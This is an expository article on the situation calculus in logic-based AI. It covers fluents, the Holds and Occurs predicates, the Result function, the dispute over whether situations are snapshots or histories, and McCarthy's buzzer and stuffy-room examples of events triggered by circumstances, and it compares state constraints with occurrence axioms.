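# How the situation calculus represents changing context

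## Situations, fluents, events and the predicates Holds and Occurs

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing a changing world and proving what would be true in it after given events. A statement whose truth can change is true or false in a particular *situation*. The computer scientist John McCarthy devised the language for the Advice Taker, a planned program that would decide what to do by reasoning from facts. In *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, a Stanford memo, McCarthy (1963) proved as a first exercise that a monkey can get bananas hanging out of its reach by moving a box under them. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave the language its name and much of its present form in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers still build on it. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) uses it to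 study how large a description of the world becomes when updated after an action, and *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses it to define which action caused an outcome when some quantities change continuously.

### One door, morning and night

Let D be a door, and let Open be a predicate, a symbol that gives a true or false statement when one applies it to a thing. Open(D) then means that the door is open. Suppose the door stands open in the morning and shut at night. Someone who records both facts in ordinary first-order logic, the standard logic of predicates and quantifiers, writes

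Open(D)

¬Open(D)

where ¬ means "not". The two lines contradict each other. Classical logic lets one derive any sentence whatever from a contradiction, so the record is useless as soon as the night's line goes in.

Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, report the common complaint that first-order logic is "static" because a sentence's truth value under an interpretation never changes. Deleting each sentence when it stops being true would keep the record consistent, but nobody could then check whether a door was open earlier or compare the two times. Brachman and Levesque distinguish revising beliefs in this way from holding a fixed belief about a changing world. For example, one can believe that John was not a student at first, then enrolled, and later graduated, without ever retracting any of it. The situation calculus is for beliefs of this second kind.

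The remedy is to give the predicate one more argument, for the situation:

Open(D, Morning)

¬Open(D, Night)

Open(D, Morning) and ¬Open(D, Night) don't contradict each other, because the predicate relates a door to a situation, and D can be open in one situation but not in another. Together, the two statements also prove that Morning ≠ Night. If Morning and Night were the same situation, we could replace Morning with Night in the first statement and get Open(D, Night), which contradicts the second. Two situations must therefore be different if a statement is true in one and false in the other. But a statement can also be true in two different situations, as when the door stays open from morning until noon.

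A constant such as D or Morning names one particular thing, and a variable such as d or s stands for any. A function symbol forms a name from other names, as Owner(D) would name the door's owner. The signs ∧, → and ↔ mean "and", "if … then" and "if and only if". The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for all" and "there is". Asking whether a situation is locked makes no sense, so authors divide the things they describe into *sorts* and let each variable range over only one sort. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* uses three sorts, for actions, situations and objects.

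### Fluents, as predicates and as terms

A *fluent* is a condition or quantity whose value can differ between situations. McCarthy took the word from Newton, who used it for a physical quantity that depends on time. McCarthy and Hayes defined a fluent as a function whose domain is the set of all situations. A propositional fluent, such as whether the door is open, has the values true and false. The angle of the door on its hinges and the time are fluents with numbers as values. McCarthy and Hayes made the time depend on the situation because they wanted to consider several situations with the same clock reading, such as the results of alternative courses of action.

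Everyday speech often leaves the hearer to supply the situation, as in "The door is open," and in 1963 McCarthy hoped to leave it out of most formulas as well. But to describe a two-bit counter that ticks every second without mentioning situations, he had to add number variables to carry the old values of the bits forward, because such a formula cannot refer to two situations at once. When formulas include situations, "the door is open wider at noon than in the morning" can be written as Angle(D, Morning) < Angle(D, Noon).

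A propositional fluent has two common notations. In Open(D, s) the fluent is a predicate that takes the situation as its last argument. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) follows this practice, also with a door: ¬IsOpen(Door1, S0) means that Door1 is not open in the initial situation S0. The other notation is

Holds(Open(D), s)

Here Open is a function symbol, and the term Open(D) names the condition that D is open. The predicate Holds relates a condition to a situation. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) uses this approach, with a separate sort for fluents and H for Holds.

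In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) called turning sentences into objects *reification* and gave an example that requires it. A program planning to stack blocks needs to record that it should put Block1 on Block2 only after Block2 is on Block3. The statement about order has to mention both conditions, but first-order logic does not allow one predicate to appear inside another, so the conditions have to become terms.

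For the door, the gain shows up as soon as one wants to speak of every condition at once. The sentence

∀f [Holds(f, Night) ↔ Holds(f, Morning)]

means that exactly the same fluents hold at night as in the morning. Someone who writes fluents as predicates needs a separate clause for Open, another for Locked, and so on through the whole vocabulary, and has to reopen the list whenever a colleague adds a fluent. (One could quantify over the predicates themselves, but that is second-order logic, a stronger and less tractable system.) The saving matters most for the frame problem, the problem of stating briefly what an event leaves unchanged.

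Reification has drawbacks, as McCarthy conceded. Open(D) and Locked(D) are now names, and logic alone allows two names to refer to the same thing. If these two did, the door would be locked whenever it was open. A theory therefore needs axioms stating that different fluent terms name different fluents. Connectives are also a problem. "Not" applies to sentences, and Open(D) is no longer a sentence, so Holds(¬Open(D), s) has no meaning until it is defined. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* treats such expressions as abbreviations and expands them until Holds applies only to simple fluents, so this one becomes ¬Holds(Open(D), s).

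For any single condition, the choice of notation makes little difference. For example, the axiom ∀d ∀s [IsOpen(d, s) ↔ Holds(Open(d), s)] lets us translate every fact about open doors from one notation to the other. The notations differ in which general statements can be written in one line.

### What an event would do, and whether it happens

An event is anything that leads from one situation to another, and an action is an event that an agent brings about. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, distinguish the type of an action from its occurrences. For example, Push(D) names the action type of pushing the door, which may occur once, many times or never in a given story.

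The function Result connects events to situations. Result(e, s) is the situation that follows if e happens in s; many authors write do(e, s). With it one can state the effect of pushing a door that opens unless it is locked:

∀d ∀s [¬Holds(Locked(d), s) → Holds(Open(d), Result(Push(d), s))]

Because Result yields a situation, one can apply Result again to that situation. Result(Shut(D), Result(Push(D), S0)) is the situation after someone pushes the door and then shuts it, since the innermost action happens first.

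The 1963 memo had no Result function. It treated a person's performing an action as a fluent, so moves(p, o, l)(s) meant that person p moves object o to location l in situation s. The operator *cause* expressed effects, with cause(π)(s) meaning that s will lead, at some point, to a situation satisfying π. This notation doesn't name the later situation. Suppose pushing the door causes it to be open and also causes the alarm to ring. There may be no single situation in which the door is open and the alarm is ringing, since the alarm may start after the door has swung shut. McCarthy had an axiom that joined two effects only when both had the same clock time. Result provides a single term for the situation after the push, so any fluent can be evaluated in that situation.

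McCarthy and Hayes introduced the function in 1969, with an extra argument for the person who acts. In one of their examples, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from that person opening it with the key. They also allowed strategies in place of single actions, and left the result undefined if the strategy never ends.

A statement about Result is conditional. It describes what would hold if the event happened, so it can be true even if the event never happens. McCarthy and Hayes wanted this property, and illustrated it with a Mr. Smith who has been offered $250 for his car. He is not going to sell, but he can still reason about the situation that would arise if he did, and he refuses because of what he concludes. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this situation is not completely defined, since it is unclear what Smith's state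 of mind would be or how quickly he would return to his office, but some facts about it are clear enough for him to make a decision.

What is missing so far is a way to state that Smith does sell, or that somebody does push the door. Brachman and Levesque list this among the limits of the basic language under the label "only hypotheticals": one cannot express that an action occurred in reality or will occur. McCarthy (2002), in *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus*, has a predicate for the purpose. Occurs(e, s) means that e in fact happens in s. A further function, Next(s), picks out the situation that actually follows s, and one axiom ties the pieces together:

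Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)

For the door, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. ¬Holds(Locked(D), S0). The door is not locked at the start; this is given.
2. Holds(Open(D), Result(Push(D), S0)). This follows from line 1 and the effect axiom.
3. Occurs(Push(D), S0). Someone pushes the door; this too is given.
4. Next(S0) = Result(Push(D), S0). This follows from line 3.
5. Holds(Open(D), Next(S0)). Lines 2 and 4 give it, by putting equals for equals.

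Take away line 3 and the proof stops at line 2, with a door that would open and perhaps never does.

Result and Occurs also behave differently when there are several events. Let Slam(D) be an event after which the door is shut. The door is open in Result(Push(D), S0) and shut in Result(Slam(D), S0), but these don't conflict because they are two possible continuations of S0. If Occurs(Push(D), S0) and Occurs(Slam(D), S0) are both true, however, Next(S0) equals both results, so the door is both open and shut in the same situation. Anyone who asserts occurrences has to keep them compatible, because Occurs marks which of the possible futures given by Result actually happens. The assertions can come from outside, as line 3 did, or from occurrence axioms, which are general rules that an event happens whenever certain fluents hold.

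### Snapshot or history

The field has two definitions of a situation, and nothing so far has depended on which one is used. For McCarthy and Hayes, a situation is "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". McCarthy's earlier memo compared it to a point in phase space, which in physics represents the full state of a system at a moment. Nobody can describe such a state completely, so one states only some facts about it. Ray Reiter, who led the work on the calculus at the University of Toronto, defined a situation in *The Situation Calculus Ontology* (1997) as a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history."

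A robot that picks up two objects shows the difference. It can pick up A and then B, or B and then A:

Result(Pickup(B), Result(Pickup(A), S0))

Result(Pickup(A), Result(Pickup(B), S0))

Either way, it ends up holding both. Brachman and Levesque, who follow Reiter, count these as two situations because their histories differ, even though the resulting states may be indistinguishable. *Progression of Decomposed Local-Effect Action Theories* (2017) gives a similar example in which moving a block from one place to another and back restores every fluent to its initial value, yet the term for the resulting situation contains two actions, while S0 contains none.

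We can state the disagreement exactly using Holds. On the strict state reading, which *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) attributes to some formalisms, two situations are equal if the same fluents hold in both. The history reading instead has the axiom that if Result(e, s) = Result(e′, s′), then e = e′ and s = s′. Under this axiom, the robot's two final situations are distinct, because their last actions, picking up A and picking up B, are different. The state axiom makes these situations equal because the same fluents hold in both, so no consistent theory of this robot can contain both axioms.

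Reiter treated situations as sequences of actions for practical reasons. A plan is then a situation, so a program can inspect it and reason about it like any other term. The situations form a tree rooted at the empty sequence, and each has many possible futures, which suits reasoning about what might happen or might have happened.

The change of meaning caused a quarrel when Levesque, Pirri and Reiter put *Foundations for the Situation Calculus*, a reference article presenting the Toronto version, up for open review. McCarthy complained that the article presented one particular system under a general title. Hayes objected more strongly, writing that "situation" now widely meant what Reiter had defined it to mean, not what it had meant for about 25 years before. He did not claim that anyone could own a term forever, but he thought it was harmful when readers failed to notice that the meaning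 had changed, and that a survey in particular ought to warn them.

Reiter replied that the article did contain a warning. Its abstract used the phrase "situations-as-histories variant", and its introduction mentioned the older view of situations as snapshots. He offered to change the title to "Foundations for a calculus of situations". He added that he knew of only one other fully specified version, by McCarthy and Tom Costello, and would have liked to see someone write down axioms for the snapshot view. This was a fair point, because the 1969 paper explains what a situation is in prose, which is largely why people could dispute the meaning.

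The mathematician Graham White doubted that there was anything to argue about. He thought snapshots and histories might be two presentations of one structure, just as the natural numbers can be built out of sets in different ways and nobody thinks the choice matters. Hayes answered that a state of the world and a sequence of actions are different kinds of thing, as a position differs from a velocity.

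Hayes has the stronger case on the narrow question, because one cannot translate freely in both directions between histories and states. Given the starting state and the effects of the actions, a history determines the state it ends in, but different histories can lead to the same state, as the robot shows. White's doubt is still useful, because both readings give the same answers about which fluents hold after which events, as long as the effect of each event depends only on the fluents that hold when it happens. The axioms for the door work unchanged on either reading. The readings differ when someone asks whether two situations are identical, or asks about the past. A history shows whether somebody has opened this door before, while the snapshot view needs a separate fluent that becomes true at the first opening and stays true.

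McCarthy's remaining objection was that the Toronto version is a "big bang" interpretation, in which every situation arises from S0. That makes it awkward to add facts about what happened before S0, and it fits badly with some counterfactuals. His example was a driver who overtakes near the top of a hill and is told afterwards that an oncoming car would have meant a head-on crash. One can reason about that situation without explaining how it came about from some first moment. The textbook section *Planning with Individuals and Relations* also points out that a state no sequence of actions can reach has no corresponding situation. If D is locked at the start and the theory contains no event of unlocking or breaking, then the history view has no situation in which D is open, while the snapshot view can include one even though nobody can get to it. McCarthy proposed treating S0 as one starting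 point among others and applying Reiter's principle of induction only to the situations that can arise from whichever start one picks.

### Three uses of "context"

The situation is one of three things that writers in this field may mean by context. In this sense, whether a statement holds in a context depends on the value of s in Holds(f, s). The vocabulary stays fixed while the facts vary. For example, a door may be open in the morning and closed at night, but the meaning of "open" stays the same.

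A context can also be a named object. In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy writes ist(c, p) for "the sentence p is true in the context c". His contexts include the Sherlock Holmes stories, in which Holmes is a detective, and the legal history of the United States, in which Holmes is a Supreme Court justice. No event leads from one context to the other, and a change of situation alone does not capture the fact that "Holmes" refers to a different man in each.

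Finally, people use "context" for whatever a theory takes for granted. The effect axiom for Push(d) mentions a lock but not a wardrobe against the far side of the door or a frame swollen by damp. McCarthy remarked that a critic can always say that an axiom is true only in a certain context, and with a little ingenuity can usually devise a wider one where it fails; even "the book is on the table" raises the question of how much gravity a spacecraft must have before "on" applies. Context in this sense appears nowhere in the formula. The wardrobe becomes part of the theory only when somebody adds a fluent for it and rewrites the axiom, and McCarthy thought that this rewriting has no natural end because there is no most general context.

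## Events set off by circumstances in a buzzer and a stuffy room

Somebody had to assert the push on the door, but a room with both vents blocked gets stuffy whether or not the storyteller mentions it. The occurrence axioms for such events have the form

conditions on s → Occurs(e, s)

In his 2002 paper, McCarthy called an event *internal* if the theory has an occurrence axiom for it. Otherwise the event is *external*, and whoever tells the story has to supply it. An event that is external in one theory can become internal in a fuller one, once somebody can state when it will happen and adds that statement as an axiom. If the world is deterministic, the limit of adding such axioms is a theory in which every event is internal.

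McCarthy had long wanted to include events other than actions. His notes *Events in Situations* (1973) already allowed several events to happen in one situation. In one example, he teaches his class while a tornado hits Texas, and afterwards the students have learned something and some houses have been knocked down. But the notes gave no rule for when an event happens.

### A circuit that never settles

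The first example in the 2002 paper is a buzzer, which has only internal events. It is made of a battery, a switch and a relay. When the switch is closed, current flows through the relay, an electromagnet that pulls the switch open. That cuts off the current, so the relay releases the switch and it closes again.

Let On(Sw) and On(R) be the fluents that the switch and the relay are on. The events of going on and off are Onn and Offf, which McCarthy spelled with extra letters to keep them apart from the fluents. Each axiom below applies to every situation s. The effect axioms are:

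Holds(On(Sw), Result(Onn(Sw), s))

Holds(On(R), Result(Onn(R), s))

¬Holds(On(Sw), Result(Offf(Sw), s))

¬Holds(On(R), Result(Offf(R), s))

There are also four occurrence axioms, one for each combination of switch and relay. When both are off, the switch goes on:

¬Holds(On(Sw), s) ∧ ¬Holds(On(R), s) → Occurs(Onn(Sw), s)

When the switch is on and the relay is still off, the relay goes on:

Holds(On(Sw), s) ∧ ¬Holds(On(R), s) → Occurs(Onn(R), s)

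When both are on, the switch goes off:

Holds(On(Sw), s) ∧ Holds(On(R), s) → Occurs(Offf(Sw), s)

When the switch is off and the relay is still on, the relay goes off:

¬Holds(On(Sw), s) ∧ Holds(On(R), s) → Occurs(Offf(R), s)

Under two further frame axioms, the switch's events leave the relay unchanged, and vice versa. Suppose both are off in S0. The first step is then as follows.

1. ¬Holds(On(Sw), S0) ∧ ¬Holds(On(R), S0). This is given.
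2. Occurs(Onn(Sw), S0), by the first occurrence axiom.
3. Next(S0) = Result(Onn(Sw), S0), by the axiom that links Occurs to Next.
4. Holds(On(Sw), Next(S0)), by the effect axiom for Onn(Sw).
5. ¬Holds(On(R), Next(S0)), by line 1 and the frame axiom for the relay.

Now the switch is on and the relay off, so a different occurrence axiom applies. Writing S1 for Next(S0), S2 for Next(S1) and so on, the same reasoning gives the whole cycle:

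| Situation | Switch | Relay | Event that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | off | off | Onn(Sw) |
| S1 | on | off | Onn(R) |
| S2 | on | on | Offf(Sw) |
| S3 | off | on | Offf(R) |
| S4 | off | off | Onn(Sw) |

The same fluents hold in S4 as in S0. If a situation is a state, S4 is S0 and the buzzer has four situations in all. If it is a history, S4 is new and the buzzer has infinitely many. (A clock that advances with every event would make S4 differ from S0 on either reading, as the blocks section explains.)

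Each occurrence axiom has two conditions. The second keeps an event from occurring when it would change nothing, which prevents conflicts like the one between pushing and slamming the door. The relay can't stay on without current, so suppose Offf(R) occurred whenever the switch was off. Suppose also that Onn(Sw) occurred whenever the relay was off. Both events would then occur in S0, and they would conflict because the switch is on after Onn(Sw) but still off after Offf(R).

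Nobody can turn this buzzer off, because the axioms fix what happens next in every situation. To allow it, McCarthy proposed an extra switch in the circuit and an axiom that fits an outside action a in just after the internal event e:

Occurs(a, s) ∧ External(a) ∧ Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(a, Result(e, s))

The earlier axiom for Next must then apply only when a single event occurs. Otherwise, Next(s) would also have to equal Result(a, s) and Result(e, s). He left the axioms for the extra switch to the reader, but it is enough to require that the extra switch also be closed for Onn(R) to occur. When somebody opens it, the circuit keeps running until the original switch is on and the relay is off. No occurrence axiom applies in that situation, so the buzzing stops.

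### The same circuit as a state constraint

Researchers had usually handled such dependencies with *state constraints*, sentences relating fluents that must be true in every situation. For the buzzer, two constraints look right. The relay is on exactly when the switch lets current through, and the switch is on exactly when the relay isn't pulling it open:

Holds(On(R), s) ↔ Holds(On(Sw), s)

Holds(On(Sw), s) ↔ ¬Holds(On(R), s)

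Put together, they give

Holds(On(R), s) ↔ ¬Holds(On(R), s)

so the relay is on if and only if it is off. No situation can satisfy this, and the theory is contradictory before anything has happened.

Both constraints describe real dependencies in the circuit, but they are never true together. In S0 and S2 the second is false. The switch then moves, which makes the second true and the first false. In S1 and S3 the first is false, and the relay moves, which makes the first true and the second false again. The occurrence axioms can describe this because they allow situations in which a dependency doesn't hold yet.

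### Four actions and seven events

The other example mixes internal and external events. It goes back to a living room that Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, furnish with a television, a plant and other objects, any of which can cover one of two ventilation ducts in the floor. McCarthy reduced the room to three fluents: Blocked1, Blocked2 and Stuffy. People can perform the actions Block1, Unblock1, Block2 and Unblock2, and the room itself can undergo Getstuffy and Ungetstuffy. The effect axioms are what one would expect:

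Holds(Blocked1, Result(Block1, s))

¬Holds(Blocked1, Result(Unblock1, s))

Holds(Blocked2, Result(Block2, s))

¬Holds(Blocked2, Result(Unblock2, s))

Holds(Stuffy, Result(Getstuffy, s))

¬Holds(Stuffy, Result(Ungetstuffy, s))

With ∨ for "or", the occurrence axioms are:

Holds(Blocked1, s) ∧ Holds(Blocked2, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Stuffy, s) → Occurs(Getstuffy, s)

[¬Holds(Blocked1, s) ∨ ¬Holds(Blocked2, s)] ∧ Holds(Stuffy, s) → Occurs(Ungetstuffy, s)

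Each event changes one fluent and leaves the other two unchanged. The assumptions that nothing else changes and that no further events occur come from circumscription, a method explained in the section on the loaded gun.

Let both vents be open and the room fresh in S0. Somebody blocks vent 1, blocks vent 2, unblocks vent 2, and blocks it again. The storyteller names four actions, and the axioms add three events:

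| Event | Kind | Vent 1 afterwards | Vent 2 afterwards | Room afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block1 | external | blocked | open | fresh |
| Block2 | external | blocked | blocked | fresh |
| Getstuffy | internal | blocked | blocked | stuffy |
| Unblock2 | external | blocked | open | stuffy |
| Ungetstuffy | internal | blocked | open | fresh |
| Block2 | external | blocked | blocked | fresh |
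| Getstuffy | internal | blocked | blocked | stuffy |

In the situation after each Block2, both vents are blocked but the air is still fresh, and in the situation after Unblock2, a vent is open but the room is still stuffy. The state constraint "the room is stuffy exactly when both vents are blocked" rules these situations out.

A referee objected that fluents for two particular vents were too special. McCarthy answered in a footnote that one could treat vents as objects and have Getstuffy occur when every vent is blocked. The footnote's axiom should also require that the room isn't already stuffy, because otherwise Getstuffy would keep occurring.

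### Skipping to the next stable situation

Usually one wants to know how the room ends up, and the moment before the air goes bad is of no interest. Result*(e, s) is the situation after e and after whatever internal events follow. Next*(s) is the next situation from s, possibly s itself, in which nothing more is due to happen. McCarthy related the two functions as follows:

Result*(e, s) = Next*(Result(e, s))

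∀e ¬Occurs(e, s) → Next*(s) = s

Occurs(e, s) → Next*(s) = Next*(Result(e, s))

Let S1 now be Result*(Block1, S0). No internal event occurs when only vent 1 is blocked, so S1 is simply Result(Block1, S0). For the next action,

Result*(Block2, S1) = Next*(Result(Block2, S1)) = Result(Getstuffy, Result(Block2, S1))

because Getstuffy occurs once and then no occurrence axiom applies. The whole story becomes

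Result*(Block2, Result*(Unblock2, Result*(Block2, Result*(Block1, S0))))

with one function application for each action that somebody performs. To prove that some property survives all the skipped events, one needs induction, which comes up again with the robot among doors.

These equations work only if the events they refer to are all internal. McCarthy also told the story by asserting the actions one by one, with Occurs(Block1, S0), then Occurs(Block2, S1), and so on. But if Block2 occurs in S1, the third equation also applies to S1, so Next* continues past S1 into the rest of the story. McCarthy clearly meant only internal events, since he describes the process as settling until another external event occurs.

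The state constraint comes back as a theorem about stable situations. Suppose no internal event occurs in s. By the first occurrence axiom, s can't have both vents blocked and fresh air. By the second, it can't have an open vent and stuffy air. What remains is

Holds(Stuffy, s) ↔ Holds(Blocked1, s) ∧ Holds(Blocked2, s)

So a dependency that would be false as a statement about all situations is true of every situation in which the room has settled. The buzzer has no such situations, because its four occurrence axioms cover all four combinations of switch and relay. There Next*(S0) = Next*(S1) = Next*(S2), and so on forever, and the equations never fix a value. In this sense Next* and Result* are undefined for the buzzer. (Strictly, a function symbol in first-order logic always has some value, but here the axioms don't determine which.)

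### Pat and Mike

So far people have acted from outside the theory. Suppose now that Pat unblocks vent 2 whenever he finds the room stuffy. McCarthy added one sentence:

Holds(Stuffy, s) → Occurs(Does(Pat, Unblock2), s)

Does(Pat, Unblock2) is the event of Pat unblocking vent 2, and it has the same effect as before. Pat's act now has an occurrence axiom, so it is an internal event, like the room's getting stuffy, and the storyteller no longer has to mention it. When someone blocks both vents, the theory yields Getstuffy, then Pat's unblocking, then Ungetstuffy. As a result, Result*(Block2, S1) is no longer a stuffy situation but a fresh one with vent 2 open. In a longer version, stuffiness first sets off the event of Pat becoming uncomfortable, and his discomfort sets off the unblocking.

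Read literally, the short sentence leads to the kind of conflict that the buzzer's double conditions prevent. Just after Pat has opened the vent, the room is still stuffy, so by his axiom he unblocks the vent again. Ungetstuffy also occurs in that situation. The room is fresh in the result of Ungetstuffy and stuffy in the result of the unblocking, yet Next equates the two results. Adding Holds(Blocked2, s) to Pat's condition removes the conflict, because he then unblocks the vent only when it is blocked.

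Mike dislikes cold air and blocks vent 2 when the room is no longer stuffy. His axiom needs the same kind of care:

¬Holds(Stuffy, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Blocked2, s) → Occurs(Does(Mike, Block2), s)

While vent 1 stays blocked, the events now repeat in a cycle. The room gets stuffy, Pat unblocks vent 2, the air clears, Mike blocks vent 2, and the room gets stuffy again. The table is the same as the buzzer's, with "vent 2 blocked" in place of "switch on" and "stuffy" in place of "relay on". No situation is stable any more, and Result* is undefined for any event that leaves the room in this cycle.

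In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) used the title phrase to mean how conveniently one can modify a set of facts to take account of new phenomena or changed circumstances. The stuffy room example does well by this standard, because adding Pat and Mike takes one sentence each and leaves the axioms about vents and air unchanged. The new sentences correctly overturn the old conclusion that the room ends up stuffy once both vents are blocked. However, anyone who adds an occurrence axiom still has to check it for collisions with all the others.

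A third person, George, wants to unblock both vents when the room becomes stuffy. Once he has opened vent 2 the air clears, and the fluents are exactly as they were before anyone had blocked that vent. Nothing in them could tell him to go on to vent 1. McCarthy therefore gave each situation a record of the one before it:

Past(Result(e, s)) = s

Holds(Stuffy, Past(Past(s))) → Occurs(Unblock1, s)

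The first line implies that if Result(e, s) = Result(e′, s′), then s = s′, because we can apply Past to both sides. McCarthy suggested a companion axiom, Lastevent(Result(e, s)) = e, which gives e = e′ in the same way. Together these give the axiom of the history reading, which distinguishes the situations the robot reaches by picking things up in two different orders. McCarthy preferred to think of situations as snapshots, but he had to include their history so that an event could depend on what happened earlier.

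### A vent that unblocks itself

Return to the state constraint for the room, and suppose that vent 1 is blocked, vent 2 is open and the air is fresh. Somebody blocks vent 2. What follows, if the constraint must be true in the next situation and as little as possible may change? Two outcomes satisfy the constraint:

- Both vents are blocked and the room is stuffy. Besides vent 2, Stuffy has changed.
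- Vent 2 is blocked, vent 1 has come open and the air is still fresh. Besides vent 2, Blocked1 has changed.

Both outcomes involve one change beyond the blocking itself, so a preference for fewer changes can't decide between them. McCarthy considered the second an unintended model, an interpretation that satisfies the axioms but that their author didn't intend, because blocking one vent shouldn't unblock the other.

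Ginsberg and Smith, who first came across this outcome, were less troubled by it. In their example, a plant stands on duct 2 in a room, and somebody moves the television onto duct 1. Their method takes the result of an action to be the nearest possible world in which its stated effects hold, and here there are two such worlds. In one the room gets stuffy, and in the other the ventilation system dislodges the plant. They took the choice between these worlds to depend on the plant's weight. Since they didn't know the weight, they gave up both the claim that the plant was still in place and the claim that the air was still fresh.

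Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, retold the story with a newspaper on duct 2 of Aunt Agatha's living room and a robot named Tyro to move the television. She too found both outcomes reasonable, but she objected that Ginsberg and Smith's method depended on how the facts were written down. If the description lists "the room is not stuffy", both outcomes appear. If it omits that line, only the stuffy outcome remains, even though the line still follows from the rest. Her own method changes as little as possible in the world described, whatever sentences describe it, so it gives both outcomes either way. To rule out the outcome in which the newspaper flies off the duct, one can rank the fluents so that avoiding changes of location takes priority over avoiding changes in stuffiness.

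Whether the second outcome is wrong depends on the ventilation. A strong draught might well blow a newspaper off a duct, but it won't move a heavy plant. The constraint doesn't include this information, because it describes only which states the room can be in, not how it gets into them. Ranking adds the information indirectly, through a rule about which changes to avoid first, while occurrence axioms state it directly. Block2 changes only Blocked2, so vent 1 stays blocked and Getstuffy then occurs. For a room with a strong draught, one would write a different axiom, in which the event that occurs is the newspaper blowing away.

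Other researchers changed the logic instead. An ordinary implication is equivalent to its contrapositive, so "if both vents are blocked, the room is stuffy" also means "if the room is fresh and vent 2 is blocked, vent 1 is open". Because of this second reading, blocking vent 2 can open vent 1. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* replaces state constraints with causal laws, first as one-way rules of inference and later in a special conditional logic, and requires every change to have a cause. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, stayed within the situation calculus and added a predicate Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes p to have the truth value v in s. In that notation, the blocked vents cause the stuffiness, but no axiom makes fresh air cause a vent to open.

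McCarthy thought most of this apparatus was unnecessary. "Actions are just a kind of event," he wrote, and he said he had to pound the table a little because so many colleagues used a separate formalism for events that nobody performs. His occurrence axiom is an ordinary implication, so its contrapositive also holds. If Getstuffy doesn't occur in s, then in s a vent is open or the room is already stuffy. But this describes s, before the event, so it gives no reason to conclude that a vent has moved in the next situation.

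### What constraints are good for

State constraints became popular as a way to handle the *ramification problem*, which is how to account for an action's indirect effects without listing them all. When a robot moves a bookcase, everything on the shelves moves too, and the bookcase may now cover a duct or hide a picture. Ginsberg and Smith argued that the number of possible indirect effects grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so nobody could write them all into the description of each action. A single constraint, that any object on a duct blocks it, covers the bookcase, the plant, the chest and any object added later.

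Ginsberg and Smith also used constraints to represent failures. An engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, so a car with a potato in its tailpipe won't start. But they noticed that the constraint is equally consistent with the engine blowing the potato out, and that a potato in an exhaust nozzle wouldn't keep a space shuttle on the ground. They therefore specified, for each action, which constraints can block it. A program works out the action's result while ignoring those constraints, then checks them. If one is violated, the action fails and nothing changes. For moving objects, the blocking constraint is that only one thing fits in a place, so the television can't go onto duct 2, where the plant is, but it can go onto duct 1. They conceded that a constraint doesn't explain why an action fails or indicate what happens to someone who tries it anyway.

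A decree makes the gap plainer, because no physical process enforces it. Lin and Reiter (1994), in *State Constraints Revisited*, imagined an emperor who allows at most one yellow block. Suppose block A is yellow and someone paints B yellow. With the decree as a constraint and as few changes as possible, A would lose its colour, which is the self-opening vent again. They proposed to turn the decree into a condition on painting, which is also more efficient. With Poss(a, s) for "action a is possible in s", the condition is

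Poss(Paint(x, c), s) ↔ Nearby(x, s) ∧ Haspaint(c, s) ∧ ∀y [Color(y, Yellow, s) ∧ c = Yellow → x = y]

One can paint block x with colour c if x is nearby and the paint is at hand. If the paint is yellow, there must also be no other yellow block.

McCarthy objected that this formula works only for a limit of one. If the emperor tolerates seven yellow blocks, the last part is useless and must be rewritten. If the decree is instead stated as a limit on the size of a set, card({x | Color(x, Yellow, s)}) ≤ 7, only the numeral has to change. He also doubted that the decree made painting a second block yellow impossible. Owning a second yellow block is dangerous, but perhaps not for a favourite of the emperor or for someone about to die anyway. He wanted the program to store the decree as a general fact and infer the condition on painting when it needed one. This is a good argument about revising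 theories, but it does not refute Lin and Reiter's point about efficiency. McCarthy acknowledged this when he remarked that efficiency conflicts with generality.

He kept state constraints for facts that don't result from a process. A block is never on top of itself, and it would be odd to invent an event that moves it off itself. But he preferred more informative constraints, such as that the top of a block is at least a centimetre higher than its bottom. Thielscher, in *Reasoning About Actions*, drew a similar line between *steady* constraints, which can't fail even for an instant, and *stabilizing* ones, which can fail briefly after an action and then become true again. The constraint that an object is in only one place is steady, and his example of a stabilizing constraint is the stuffy room.

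A program that mixes steady constraints with delayed effects can reach wrong conclusions. For example, a bowl of soup on a table spills if one side of the table is lifted, but not if both sides are lifted together. When both sides are lifted, a program that works out the consequences one at a time may derive that the left side is in the air before it derives the same for the right. The rule about spilling then applies, and the program wrongly concludes that the soup stains the tablecloth. Thielscher's remedy is to bring all the steady constraints up to date before any delayed effect may follow.

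McCarthy accepted constraints in a second kind of case, where a process exists and nobody cares about its course. A coin dropped on the floor bounces for about a second and then lies still. One can write directly about the end:

Holds(On(coin, floor), Result*(Drop(coin), s)) ∧ [Holds(Heads(coin), Result*(Drop(coin), s)) ∨ Holds(Tails(coin), Result*(Drop(coin), s))]

Result* leaves out the individual bounces and gives only the situation after they end. McCarthy thought the quarrel over the vent might be treated the same way, since Pat and Mike would normally reach an agreement before long. A theory could predict that they would agree without predicting what they would agree on.

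The shortcut is safe as long as no intermediate event has a lasting effect. Thielscher described a circuit where one can. Closing a switch completes the path to a lamp and also powers a relay, which pulls open a second switch on the lamp's path. The lamp may therefore flash before it goes dark, and the flash may trigger a light detector that then stays on. Because the lamp is off at both the start and the end, a method that compares only those two states leads to the wrong conclusion that the detector is certainly still off.

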